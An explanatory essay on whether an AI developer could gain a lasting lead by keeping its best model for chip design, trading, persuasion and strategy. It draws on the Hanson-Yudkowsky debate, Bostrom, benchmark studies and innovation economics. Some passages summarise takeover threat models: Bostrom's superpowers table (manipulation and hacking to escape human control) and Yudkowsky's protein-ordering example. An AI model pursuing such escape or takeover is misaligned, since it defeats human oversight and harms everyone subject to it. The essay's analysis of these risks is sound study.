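# Could an AI developer turn its own models into a lasting lead? Chip design, trading, persuasion and strategy

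## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train general-purpose AI models and earn money by letting other people use them. A developer can also use a model for its own work, whether or not outsiders have access to it, which is called internal use or internal deployment. Some people think internal use could end up mattering far more than sales. They argue that if one developer had a model clearly better than everyone else's at thinking in general, that developer would gain an edge in every business that depends on thinking at about the same time, and could spend the profits on an even better model before anyone caught up. After a few rounds of this, one company, or the country it belongs to, might hold a lead that nobody could close.

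Suppose a developer finishes training such a model in January, keeps quiet about it, and goes on renting out last year's model. Its hardware engineers use copies of the new model to design a processor that runs the company's software on half the electricity. Other copies trade shares and currencies with the company's own cash. The public-affairs staff use the model to write and test messages for voters in a district where the company wants to build a data centre, and the chief executive uses it to decide which supplier to buy and which rival to worry about. By December, savings from the new chips and profits from trading have paid for a training run that no competitor can afford, the voters have approved the site, and the next model is better at all four jobs.

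The story is invented. It would differ from ordinary business success because a single improvement to the model would help in four unrelated fields, and the gains would go back into improving the model. Economists and AI theorists were arguing about that combination well before any developer had a model worth keeping to itself.

### UberTool Corp and Engelbart's team

In November 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, wrote a post on his blog about an imaginary company called UberTool Corp. The post began a long exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, about whether an AI system could improve itself very quickly, which they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange.

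In Hanson's account, one type of tool "aids" another if people use it to improve the other. These relations can form a circle, in which A aids B, B aids C, C aids D, and D aids A. When the circle is short and each link is strong, the whole set of tools can improve unusually fast. Hanson called this a storm of mutual improvement. Such storms usually fade, and he counted at most three in human history that were large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. In later posts he identified these as the arrival of humans, farming and industry.

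Hanson then asked the reader to imagine being a venture capitalist considering UberTool's business plan. The company has chosen a set of tools that can help improve one another, and it wants millions of dollars to improve them rapidly. It may sell some minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements to itself and concentrate on tools that make its own toolmakers more productive. It plans to continue until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. The potential payoff is so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify the investment, so Hanson asked what it would take to convince the investor that UberTool had that chance. Yudkowsky answered that the company's innovation would have to rank with animal brains, human brains, farming and industry. He added that he would distrust an UberTool that talked about discounted cash flows, because people who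 believed in such a plan would not act that way.

An AI model fits the role of UberTool's tools quite well. In a loop of only a few steps, the model helps engineers design chips, the chips make training cheaper, and the training produces a better model.

Hanson then looked for a real UberTool, and the closest he could find was the team of Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer at the Stanford Research Institute. In a 1962 paper, Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, which his team would use to build better tools. He then led a skilled team that pursued this plan for years. In 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first computer mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world, but he had understood the most powerful invention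 of his century earlier and in more detail than almost anyone. If such a head start were enough, his team should have been very successful.

It did not. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed, as Hanson (2008) recounts in *Friendly Teams*. His ideas left a large legacy, but the team displaced nobody, and its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubts that the team was missing only a few insights. He thinks that even a demonstration of modern software would have made little difference to Engelbart. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users, so a team that works alone misses most of them.

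Engelbart's is a single case, and it doesn't match UberTool exactly. He showed his inventions to a hall full of fellow professionals, whereas UberTool would have kept its tools secret. His tools also left all the thinking to people, so each round of improvement could go no faster than his staff could work. Yudkowsky gave a similar explanation for the failure. He thought the decisive property was "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next improvement, and that human brains had enough of it to take over the planet but Engelbart's office did not. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the term, and that he did not see why AI systems should build on past successes any more than human teams of toolmakers do.

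### The question at Jane Street

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated the intelligence explosion in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm in New York. The idea comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a better one, which would design a better one still. The motion was that the first movers in such an explosion would soon control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers and the first industrialists did of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson argued against it.

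Hanson's rough history gives a standard for judging what "dominate" means. In it, early humans displaced their rivals almost entirely, because other species could neither copy them nor trade with them. Farming spread about half through farmers who took over new land and half through neighbours who copied them. Industry gave its birthplaces a smaller advantage still. Edinburgh gained something by being early, and northern Europe gained more, but they needed each other and a large economy around them, and other people could copy what they did. To win the debate, Yudkowsky had to show that AI would reverse this trend towards wider sharing.

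Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than the motion suggests. When an audience member asked whether an object the size of the room, brought back from a thousand years in the future, could take over the present world, Hanson said he had no doubt that it could. He accepted that very capable machines would come and that growth might become much faster, but he disputed that one small group would get there alone. Kaj Sotala, who summarised the exchange for the book, reports that Hanson gave less than a 1% chance, and Yudkowsky more than 10%, that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful.

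Those odds apply to a "brain in a box in a basement" that starts with almost nothing and beats the whole world within weeks, not to the developer in the January story. A present-day developer starts with money, staff, customers and a lot of computing power, and could take years to succeed. That version of the claim is weaker and so easier to satisfy, and someone who agrees with Hanson about the basement scenario could still take it seriously.

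Two terms from the debate, architecture and content, come up throughout the subject. Architecture is how a thinking system is organised, as opposed to what it knows. (In machine learning it also has a narrower meaning, the design of a model's neural network, the web of adjustable numbers inside it.) Content is the knowledge, data and specialised skill that serve particular tasks. Hanson illustrated the difference with a city. Somebody could build a better-planned New York in the desert, with the roads and subways in the right places, but few people would move there, because New York is good for the many people there doing many specific things. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a design and a function. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), his own account of the evening, Hanson wrote that the key issue is how many powerful insights into the architecture of thinking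 are left to discover.

An audience member with a professional interest in the matter pointed out that a box meant to "make all the money in the world" would still have to deal with the exchanges, learn the bugs in their protocols and phone the people who run them, all at human speed. Building a tank factory would also be slow, however fast the box could think. Yudkowsky answered that a sufficiently clever system need not use existing infrastructure if it can build its own, and gave the example of ordering custom proteins by email from laboratories that deliver in three days.

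Before the debate, 45 people backed Yudkowsky and 40 backed Hanson. Afterwards, 32 backed Yudkowsky and 33 backed Hanson, with many more undecided. The moderator called the count highly unscientific, and Hanson said that contrarians usually win such votes.

### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, called the end point a "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, meaning technological and other advantages large enough to permit complete world domination. Participants in an online reading group on the book looked for a historical example in the comments on Katja Grace's post *Superintelligence 7* (2014). One proposed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in each of which a few hundred men defeated a state of millions. Others replied that disease was responsible for much of the Spanish success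 and that many local rebels had joined the Spanish. Such an advantage is therefore hard to identify even five centuries later.

Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on the competition. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also suggests that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, since the winner might have to be safe from every present and future attack.

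Bostrom was writing mainly about an AI system that pursues control for itself, but others have applied the idea to countries. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series on advanced AI, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) argues that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will give a decisive economic and military advantage, and he treats the contest with China as a race for that advantage.

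Bostrom lists six things an AI system would have to be good at, which he calls "cognitive superpowers". Grace's next post, *Superintelligence 8* (2014), describes each one and its use. Four of them correspond fairly well to things a developer might do with its own model.

| Superpower | What it would be for, in Bostrom's scenario | Nearest use by a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Technology research | Military force, surveillance, space transport | Chip design |
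| Economic productivity | Money to spend on a takeover | Trading |
| Social manipulation | Support, influence over people, escape from human control | Persuasion |
| Strategizing | Distant goals, overcoming opposition | Strategy |
| Intelligence amplification | Making the system itself more intelligent | AI research; chip design indirectly |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escape from human control | No lawful counterpart |

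Some of these matches are loose. Trading is only one way to make money, and chip design is a small part of technology. Chip design also belongs partly with intelligence amplification, because better chips mean more computing power for the next model.

A bigger difference is how strong the ability has to be. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do combined. But a trading desk makes money if it is somewhat better than the people on the other side of its trades, and a chip team is worth having if its chips beat the ones the company could buy. A developer could therefore profit in all four fields without any superpower, though that profit would fall far short of world domination.

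### The argument in five steps

The argument has five parts, and each can fail for its own reasons.

1. Transfer: an improvement in a general system raises performance in many fields. This fails if the improvement shows up mainly in a few fields, such as programming and mathematics, and does little for a trader or a campaign manager.
2. Exclusivity: the developer has the better system to itself for some time, and gains more by using it than by selling it. This fails if rivals soon have something as good, or if customers would pay more for access than the developer could earn on its own.
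3. Conversion: better performance in a field becomes money, computing power, influence or better decisions. This fails if the developer lacks the complementary assets, meaning the factories, data, customers, licences and capital that an innovation needs before it earns anything.
4. Persistence: the gains feed back into the lead faster than rivals catch up. This fails if diffusion, the spread of a technology through sale, copying, staff moves, publication or theft, brings the followers level first.
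5. Dominance: the lead becomes control of markets or superiority over other states. This fails if governments or rivals can still tax, regulate, break up, seize or jointly outweigh whatever the leader has built.

UberTool's business plan needs all five conditions. Its tools must be broadly useful, it must keep them private, they must lower its costs, they must keep improving faster than everyone else's, and nobody must stop it from entering most of the world's industries. Engelbart's team had broadly useful tools and did not try hard to keep them secret. On Hanson's account, the team lacked persistence because its tools did not speed up the making of better tools. The team also ran out of funding, so it had a problem with conversion too.

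Conversion is easy to take for granted because clever people often do well in everyday life. Grace quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis's review of Bostrom's book. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans a spectacular gain in power over other animals. Davis answered that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggested that a superintelligent computer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, with a far bigger brain but no power to rule over anyone.

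The reading group discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took part, said that even this would leave the team with only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. One participant suggested that the team could make up the difference by stealing. Christiano thought it significantly more likely that others would take an economically dominant firm's assets by force. But he allowed that if a resource that had seemed minor, such as the capacity to do AI research, suddenly turned out to be most of what mattered, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might find itself with 90%.

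If the argument fails partway along, the developer still gains something. If everything holds except persistence, the developer does very well for a time and then faces normal competition. If only dominance fails, the developer becomes enormously rich but still has to obey courts and pay taxes. Dominance, the last step, also means different things for a company and for a country. A company could come to control several markets while its own government keeps the power to break it up, and a government could gain a military lead from a model that earns its developer very little.

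## Does a better general AI get better at everything?

Whether a single improvement to a model gives its developer better chips, trades and campaign messages depends on what was improved. A better way of learning should help with almost any task, but a large new collection of circuit designs should help mainly with circuits. Yudkowsky expected big gains from architecture, which would extend to every field. Hanson expected most gains to come from content, one field at a time.

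### Six reasons and six replies

In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson lists Yudkowsky's six reasons for believing that very powerful insights into thinking in general remain undiscovered, and answers each one.

One reason was the human IQ factor. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which looks like a sign of some general ingredient in thinking that a designer could supply in larger amounts. Hanson thought the pattern could have more ordinary explanations. Talented people may marry each other, so that unrelated talents end up in the same families. Skill at one task may help with another, or brains may differ in some chemical resource that every task uses. None of these explanations requires clever people to have differently organised brains.

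People also make specific mistakes in reasoning, and Yudkowsky thought this suggested that a better-designed mind could avoid them. Hanson replied that every mind has to balance accuracy against speed and cost, and that it is unclear how much people's biases harm them in ordinary choices. Cheaper computing would increase accuracy without any new insight.

Two more reasons were that humans completely dominate chimpanzees and that a chimpanzee cannot work as a scientist in human society. Hanson attributed human dominance to culture, the ability to accumulate insights and pass them on. Culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough of it, and language and free hands helped humans cross that threshold. People with low IQs cannot do top-level science either, and there is no reason to think they lack a piece of architecture. Chimpanzees seem clever enough for simple jobs, but like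 most animals they refuse to take orders.

Yudkowsky also pointed to science, an invention that brought progress in many unrelated fields. Hanson suspected that people had tried similar things many times on too small a scale, and noted that nobody's brain had to change for science to work. The last reason was that researchers aiming at artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can do the full range of human mental work), concentrated on architecture and shared little content. Hanson answered that they were a small community, and that the vast majority of AI researchers spent their time collecting small insights.

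These replies mostly offer another explanation for the same fact, which weakens Yudkowsky's evidence but doesn't show that the big insights don't exist. Hanson therefore added five reasons of his own for thinking them rare. Research on innovation finds that most value comes from many small improvements, and that widely useful innovations are rarer and need many small ones to support them. An innovation that improved all mental work would be useful extremely widely. Hanson also argued that the arrival of humans, farming and industry each made the population that people could support grow faster, without raising it immediately. He inferred that all three had worked mainly by spreading innovations further and faster.

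Hanson's remaining reasons came from AI research. Older researchers commonly held that new architectures are nearly always rearrangements of old ones. Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko, the program whose architecture Yudkowsky most respected, and concluded from it that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge. Most successes in AI had come when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power. Hanson added that recent successes, such as the win by IBM's Watson on a television quiz show, owed more to combining many small contributions than to new architecture.

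Hanson made the objection more specific in 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He argued that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, and that each task uses many specialised modules, in a brain or in software. A system that performs well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules. To become a far better innovator across that range, it would need much better versions of thousands of them, and a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons could not produce that many. He compared the idea of one project inventing superintelligence to a person in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and will involve iron and coal, and who might then picture a blacksmith forging himself an industry.

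### Scoring the debate

Some of these disagreements now have answers. Hanson had hopes for Cyc, Lenat's later project, in which people typed in facts about the world by hand for a program to reason from. Yudkowsky thought Cyc understood almost nothing about the real world. He was plainly right, since systems that learn from ordinary text have overtaken Cyc at nearly everything. By 2011 Hanson conceded that Cyc might have the wrong content or format.

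Yudkowsky's view of computing power held up much worse. In the 2008 exchange, he guessed that a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's. AI progress since then has relied on enormous and growing amounts of computing power. Someone who believed Hanson in 2008 would have been much less surprised by the following years than someone who believed Yudkowsky.

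Yudkowsky also expected AI systems to differ so much in design that improvements to one would be hard to transfer to another. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they usually do once a technology matures, and they did. Most leading models use some version of the Transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that handles text, images and speech. A better Transformer is useful in many fields, which supports the argument for transfer, but rivals who use the same design can also adopt the improvement, which weakens the argument for a lasting lead.

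Hanson's prediction of thousands of separate modules has held up less well. A training run adjusts all the numbers in a model together, and a single project gets better at thousands of tasks at once without anyone writing one module for contract law and another for chemistry. But the model learns these tasks from a vast amount of text that millions of people wrote, which is content in Hanson's sense. He had predicted that future superintelligences would owe their abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources". This describes today's language models well, even though he misjudged how they would acquire that content.

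### Where the progress came from

If Hanson were right about small insights, modern AI should be the result of many improvements of roughly similar size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tested this for the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Earlier researchers had estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given quality by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

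The team took a small Transformer, undid one improvement at a time and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same score. Most of the improvements had cut the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Their gains also overlapped, so all the improvements tested, including the switch to the Transformer, gave a combined gain of 7.9 times at this small scale, rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

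The researchers then trained Transformers and an older design, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), at a series of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale: the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending that trend to the computing budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from switching to an early form of the Transformer. A later change in how developers divide computing between a bigger model and more data contributes a further factor of 3.7, and improvements whose value does not depend on scale contribute 2.6. Multiplied together, the gains total about 3,360, which is well short of 22,000 but much closer than the small-scale result. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total, measured logarithmically because the gains multiply.

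One architectural idea did far more than all the small refinements, as Yudkowsky would have hoped. But it helped little on a small machine, which fits Hanson's remark about waiting for cheap hardware. For a developer seeking a lead, the most important consequence is that whoever has the most computing power gains the most from the same published idea. The appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which better algorithms raise ability only while there is enough computing power to exploit them. An AI that invented brilliant algorithms overnight would then have to wait for more chips before it could make full use of them.

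However, the 88% depends on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments was tiny, with 29 million adjustable numbers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a post from a research organisation that tracks the field, criticises an earlier version of the work for extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. The post also notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in the computing used to train them, which better data would explain more easily than scale would.

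Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the contribution of data directly by training small models with different combinations of publicly known model-building recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer text cut the computing needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. This suggests that the content of the training text mattered more than the recipes, but Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. They think its main contribution was to make very large training runs possible, and that data quality may matter less for large models, which have capacity to spare.

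Patel and Han found that training on the Pile, which includes medical papers, legal opinions, patents and computer code, led to lower scores than training on an older collection of ordinary web pages. They suggest that much of this specialised text did little to help on their test, which consisted mostly of general multiple-choice questions in English. So training on good text from one field may do little for performance in another, at least in a small model.

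### A model with one general ability

A simple formula helps to separate what a general improvement does from what it leaves alone. Suppose that a model's score in field *d* is

score in field *d* = *a*<sub>d</sub> + *b*<sub>d</sub> × *g* + remainder

*g* is the model's general ability, which is the same in every field. *a*<sub>d</sub> is a starting level for the field, and *b*<sub>d</sub> is how many points the field gains from each extra unit of general ability. The remainder is whatever is special to this model in this field, such as private data or extra training. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a new model raises *g* from 10 to 14.

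| Field | *a* | *b* | Remainder | Score at *g* = 10 | Score at *g* = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 10 | 5 | +2 | 62 | 82 |
| Drafting contracts | 30 | 2 | −1 | 49 | 57 |
| Picking shares | 48 | 0.2 | 0 | 50 | 50.8 |

The new model is better at all three tasks, but it gains 20 points at programming and less than one at picking shares. A rival with a general ability of only 12 but excellent private market data, which gives it a remainder of +4, would score 54.4 at picking shares and beat the new model.

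Real scores don't rise in straight lines, because a test has a floor and a ceiling. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), allows for this with an S-shaped curve for each test. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that each curve has a difficulty, the ability level at which the test is most sensitive, and a slope, which sets how narrow the sensitive range is. With a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 10, a model that goes from 9 to 11 raises its expected score from about 27% to 73%. One that goes from 14 to 16 gains less than two percentage points. The same general improvement can therefore greatly improve results in a field at one point and barely change them a year later.

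### What the test scores show

Each time researchers have looked for the general ability *g* in large tables of scores, they have found something like it. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how different benchmarks rank the same models, using a measure that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The typical figure is 0.73, and it falls only from 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category to 0.68 for two in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

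Part of this agreement between tests comes from the models' release dates. A model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any test, so scores correlate even on unrelated tests. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tried to remove this effect, using 96 versions of recent models with scores on all twelve of his benchmarks. The leading factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the tests shared before he adjusted for release dates, and 59.6% after. The size of the drop is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with no drop at all. Zhu's scores and those in the 156-model study come from the same company, Artificial Analysis, so the two results are less independent than they look.

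Four of Zhu's benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks with software tools, which is closer to what a developer would want from internal use. A plain average of a model's other scores predicted 77% of the variation in these four. Describing the model with three factors instead raised that to 81%, but the gain disappeared under some statistical methods. A developer that knew only its model's general level could therefore guess fairly well how the model would do on work-like tests.

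In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) came closest to fitting the formula above. They analysed more than 4,000 open models, many of them variations on a few base models, and split each result into a general factor, a remainder specific to each of six benchmarks, and noise. The general factor rose strongly and reliably with model size, as did the remainder for a test of broad knowledge. But size made almost no difference to the remainders for two sets of hard reasoning questions. The remainder for following instructions depended almost entirely on how developers had tuned the model. Some of the tuning that improved it was associated with worse results on a test of looser, story-based reasoning, so a developer can raise performance in one field while lowering it in another.

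AI models may also have more than one broad ability. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models on six domains of creative work and found a common creativity factor, which barely weakened after the researchers removed the effect of abstract reasoning.

None of these studies shows why the common factor exists. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer that raises it improves at everything. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve them all at once because customers want them all. Both would produce much the same scores. Hanson made the same point about people in 2014, arguing that a common factor would appear even if the brain's modules varied independently, because most tasks use many modules.

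The post gives a little evidence for the contingent world. After the general factor, the next pattern in Epoch AI's data was that some models were good at long tasks with software but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models of 2024 and 2025 fitted this pattern best, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product. The post describes this second pattern as statistically weak.

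This difference matters a great deal to whether a developer's lead would last. In the deep world, one breakthrough could improve its chips, trading and planning together. In the contingent world, the developer would have to invest in each field separately, and specialist firms could match it in their own fields.

A strong common factor is also a poor guide to how much a field gains, even in the deep world. In the invented table, all three scores would rank a series of models in the same order as long as the remainders stayed fixed, so the correlations would be perfect, yet share-picking would barely improve. Before his analysis, Zhu rescaled every test to the same average and spread, which is normal practice but removes the differences in *b* that a developer would care about. The index has a related weakness because its intervals depend on modelling assumptions, much as IQ's do. *General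 capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that going from an IQ of 85 to 100 is not really the same improvement as going from 115 to 130.

### Uneven abilities

A single scale works worst when it ranks people alongside models. Most people solve certain visual puzzles almost perfectly but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, and many models have shown the opposite pattern. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, therefore gives each model and each group of people four scores instead of one.

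By late August 2026, the best models outperformed every human group, including committees of experts, on scientific knowledge and reasoning, a category that includes very hard mathematics. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best model scored 94.6% and experts 81.2%. According to the post, however, such tests reward breadth of recall more than the ability to do research. On long tasks, such as freelance projects and large programming jobs, the best models were only just reaching the level of a skilled generalist. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but were still behind experts.

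These placings are rough. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark, and their human results on long tasks came from a few measurements. Four of the ten runs of the statistical model placed the human groups noticeably differently on the long-task axis. Models were also improving quickly on long tasks, and the central forecast was that they would pass committees of experts by mid-2027. Even so, a model that beats every expert at answering science questions but only roughly matches a generalist at finishing a project is not equally good at everything.

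The four axes may not be the right ones either. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that the number of abilities researchers find depends on which models and tests they include. It also argues that believing in one to three underlying abilities is inconsistent with believing in a jagged profile of strengths and weaknesses.

### Which fields should gain most

The unevenness arises partly because AI developers can train a system directly on the measure they use to judge it. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts this with medicine, where practical and ethical limits prevent researchers from improving treatments by rapid trial and error against a score. So if someone can score the results in a field, developers can make fast progress there without understanding it well.

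In 2013, Katja Grace examined decades of progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and other areas. She found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports her warning that these figures were probably optimistic, partly because progress is likely to be faster on problems where it can be measured well.

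Fields where performance is hard to score need some other source of training. One objection to rapid automation is that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) looks for strong versions of this objection and concludes that a data shortage probably wouldn't stop AI progress from accelerating, though it would slow progress down. If future models can learn new jobs from far fewer examples, the gap between easily scored fields and the rest should narrow.

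For now, a better general model should help most in fields where feedback is fast, cheap and checkable. Programming is the clearest case, because a computer can test a program in seconds at almost no cost. Parts of chip design are similar, since engineers can simulate a circuit before it is made. Traders also get quick feedback from markets, but luck affects each result so much that it is hard to tell whether a trade was a good decision. A campaign can survey people about a message within a day, but it takes much longer to learn whether the message changed any votes. A company that decides to build a factory, or a government that decides to confront a rival, may wait years for the outcome and can never see what would have happened had it chosen differently.

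## When would a developer keep its best model rather than sell it?

A developer can use a model and sell it at the same time. Its engineers can design chips with some copies while customers draft contracts with others, because copying a model costs almost nothing. The computers that run the copies are expensive, so they limit how much work everyone can do in total. Keeping a model off the market therefore makes sense only if the developer gains from other people not having it, or has a better use for the computers that would have served them.

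Hanson's UberTool planned to keep its main improvements to itself, assuming that this would earn more than selling them. Economists have been asking since the 1960s when that assumption is true.

### Using an invention or licensing it

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated an invention as information, which is hard to sell. A buyer can't tell what the information is worth until he has seen it, and then he no longer needs to pay for it. The first buyer can also copy it cheaply and resell it. Arrow concluded that, without legal protection, the owner can have an effective monopoly only by using the information instead of selling it. He did not think this would work very well either, because using the information in production reveals at least part of it, employees take it to other firms, and the owner may be worse at exploiting it than someone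 else would be.

AI developers have got round much of this problem by renting out access. The model stays on the developer's computers, and a customer can try it for a few dollars without receiving a copy. A rival can still copy some of the model's ability by training its own model on the answers (distillation). Even so, a developer is under much less pressure to use its invention privately than Arrow's inventor was.

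Arrow then assumed that there were no leaks and that the inventor could charge other firms a royalty. In a made-up example, many competing firms make a product at a cost of $60 a unit, so the price is also $60. The number of units customers buy is 100 minus the price in dollars, or 40. An inventor then finds a cheaper way to make the product.

| | Small invention | Drastic invention |
|---|---|---|
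| New cost per unit | $50 | $10 |
| Price that would earn the inventor most | $75 | $55 |
| Price customers actually pay | $60 | $55 |
| Units sold | 40 | 45 |
| Royalty per unit | $10 | $45 |
| Income from licensing | $400 | $2,025 |
| Profit from making every unit itself | $400 | $2,025 |

With the small invention, the inventor would like a price of $75 but can't get it, because any firm can go back to the old method and sell at $60. With the drastic one, the inventor's preferred price is below the old cost, so no firm using the old method can survive. The last two rows are the same in both cases. Even an invention that could wipe out every existing firm gives its owner no reason to enter the industry, as long as the owner can collect the full royalty and the other firms can use the invention equally well.

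UberTool's plan therefore works only if one of those conditions fails. For AI models, the first often does. Developers mostly charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes. A chip company that saves a billion dollars with a model's help pays the same rate as a student who uses it for homework, so the developer gets only a small part of those savings.

The choice also depends on who is already in the industry. Suppose one firm controls it, makes each unit for $60, and earns $400 by selling 20 units at $80. The drastic invention would raise its profit to $2,025, so it would pay up to $1,625 for the invention. A newcomer has no existing profits to lose, so it would gain the whole $2,025 by taking over the market. If the established firm believed the inventor was about to enter, it would pay up to $2,025 to prevent this, since refusing would leave it with nothing. An AI developer that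 could plausibly enter an industry can therefore charge more for staying out.

Arrow didn't deal with this bargaining. Winter (2006) points out in *The Logic of Appropriability* that Arrow assumed only the monopolist could make the invention, so there was nobody to bargain with. Winter thinks an outside inventor would often be too weak to get the invention's full value, and credits the economist David Teece with explaining why.

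### Who owns the rest of the business

Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 article, describes how EMI, a British records and electronics company, lost the market for its own invention. One of its engineers, Godfrey Hounsfield, invented the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional pictures of the inside of the body. EMI introduced the scanner in the United States in 1973. It lost its market lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth year.

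EMI's scanner was more complicated than anything hospitals were used to, so hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI was not set up to provide. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment, had good reputations for service, and could copy the scanner's essential features once it was on sale. Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention in 1979, the same year the failure of the scanner business forced EMI to accept a rescue by another company.

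EMI lacked complementary assets. Teece divides these into generic assets, which many suppliers can offer, and specialised assets, which have to fit the invention. If an invention is hard to copy and needs only generic assets, he recommends contracts and licensing. If it is easy to copy and needs specialised assets, the inventor should try to own them, provided it can get them before its imitators do. If someone else already controls the assets, they may take most of the profit whatever the inventor does.

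The answer differs between uses of the same model. A developer can most easily keep software work for itself, because it already has programmers, computers and paying users. A model that was good at finding drugs would be less useful to the developer without laboratories, clinical trials and approval from regulators. Drug companies have all of these, so the developer might do better by selling the model to one or forming a partnership.

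Teece also notes that the owner of a secret invention can buy complementary assets before announcing it, while the sellers still don't know why those assets are about to become valuable. A developer with a secret model could sign contracts for electricity, factory capacity or data at ordinary prices, but it would need enough cash and time. A few months might be enough to sign the contracts, but not to build a factory or a sales force.

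Winter's version of the choice is a multiplication. Each strategy creates some total benefit *V*, and the inventor keeps a share *S* of it, so its income is *S* × *V*. Suppose that selling a model would create $100 billion of benefit, of which the developer keeps 10%, or $10 billion. Using it privately would create only $15 billion, but the developer would keep 80%, or $12 billion. The developer is better off keeping the model, and everyone else loses $87 billion. (The figures are invented, but Winter does warn that inventors who want a large share may choose strategies with a much smaller total.)

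A seller may keep very little of the value created by a technology as widely useful as AI. Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, argues that the pioneers of general-purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, typically capture a tiny fraction of the value they create. He thought AI might eventually become such a technology. The small share left to sellers is probably the best economic reason to expect developers to look for private uses. But Teece also notes that general-purpose technologies improve faster when they have many demanding users, which a developer that sold nothing would lack.

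### An advantage that everyone can buy

David Wingate, Barclay Burns and Jay Barney seem to argue against any lasting lead from AI in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why AI Will Not Provide Sustainable Competitive Advantage*. They expect AI to transform economies and raise whole markets without giving any single company a lasting edge. If every airline can rent the same model, the model can't explain why one airline does better than another. In the University of Utah's *Don't look to AI for a competitive advantage*, Barney says that "everyone will have to change" in response to AI. He and his co-authors expect human creativity to make the difference between firms.

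This seems right about the airlines, but the argument applies only once AI is widely used, and a model that its developer keeps secret is not widely used. The argument is actually a reason to keep the model secret, since selling it to everyone would give them all the same advantage.

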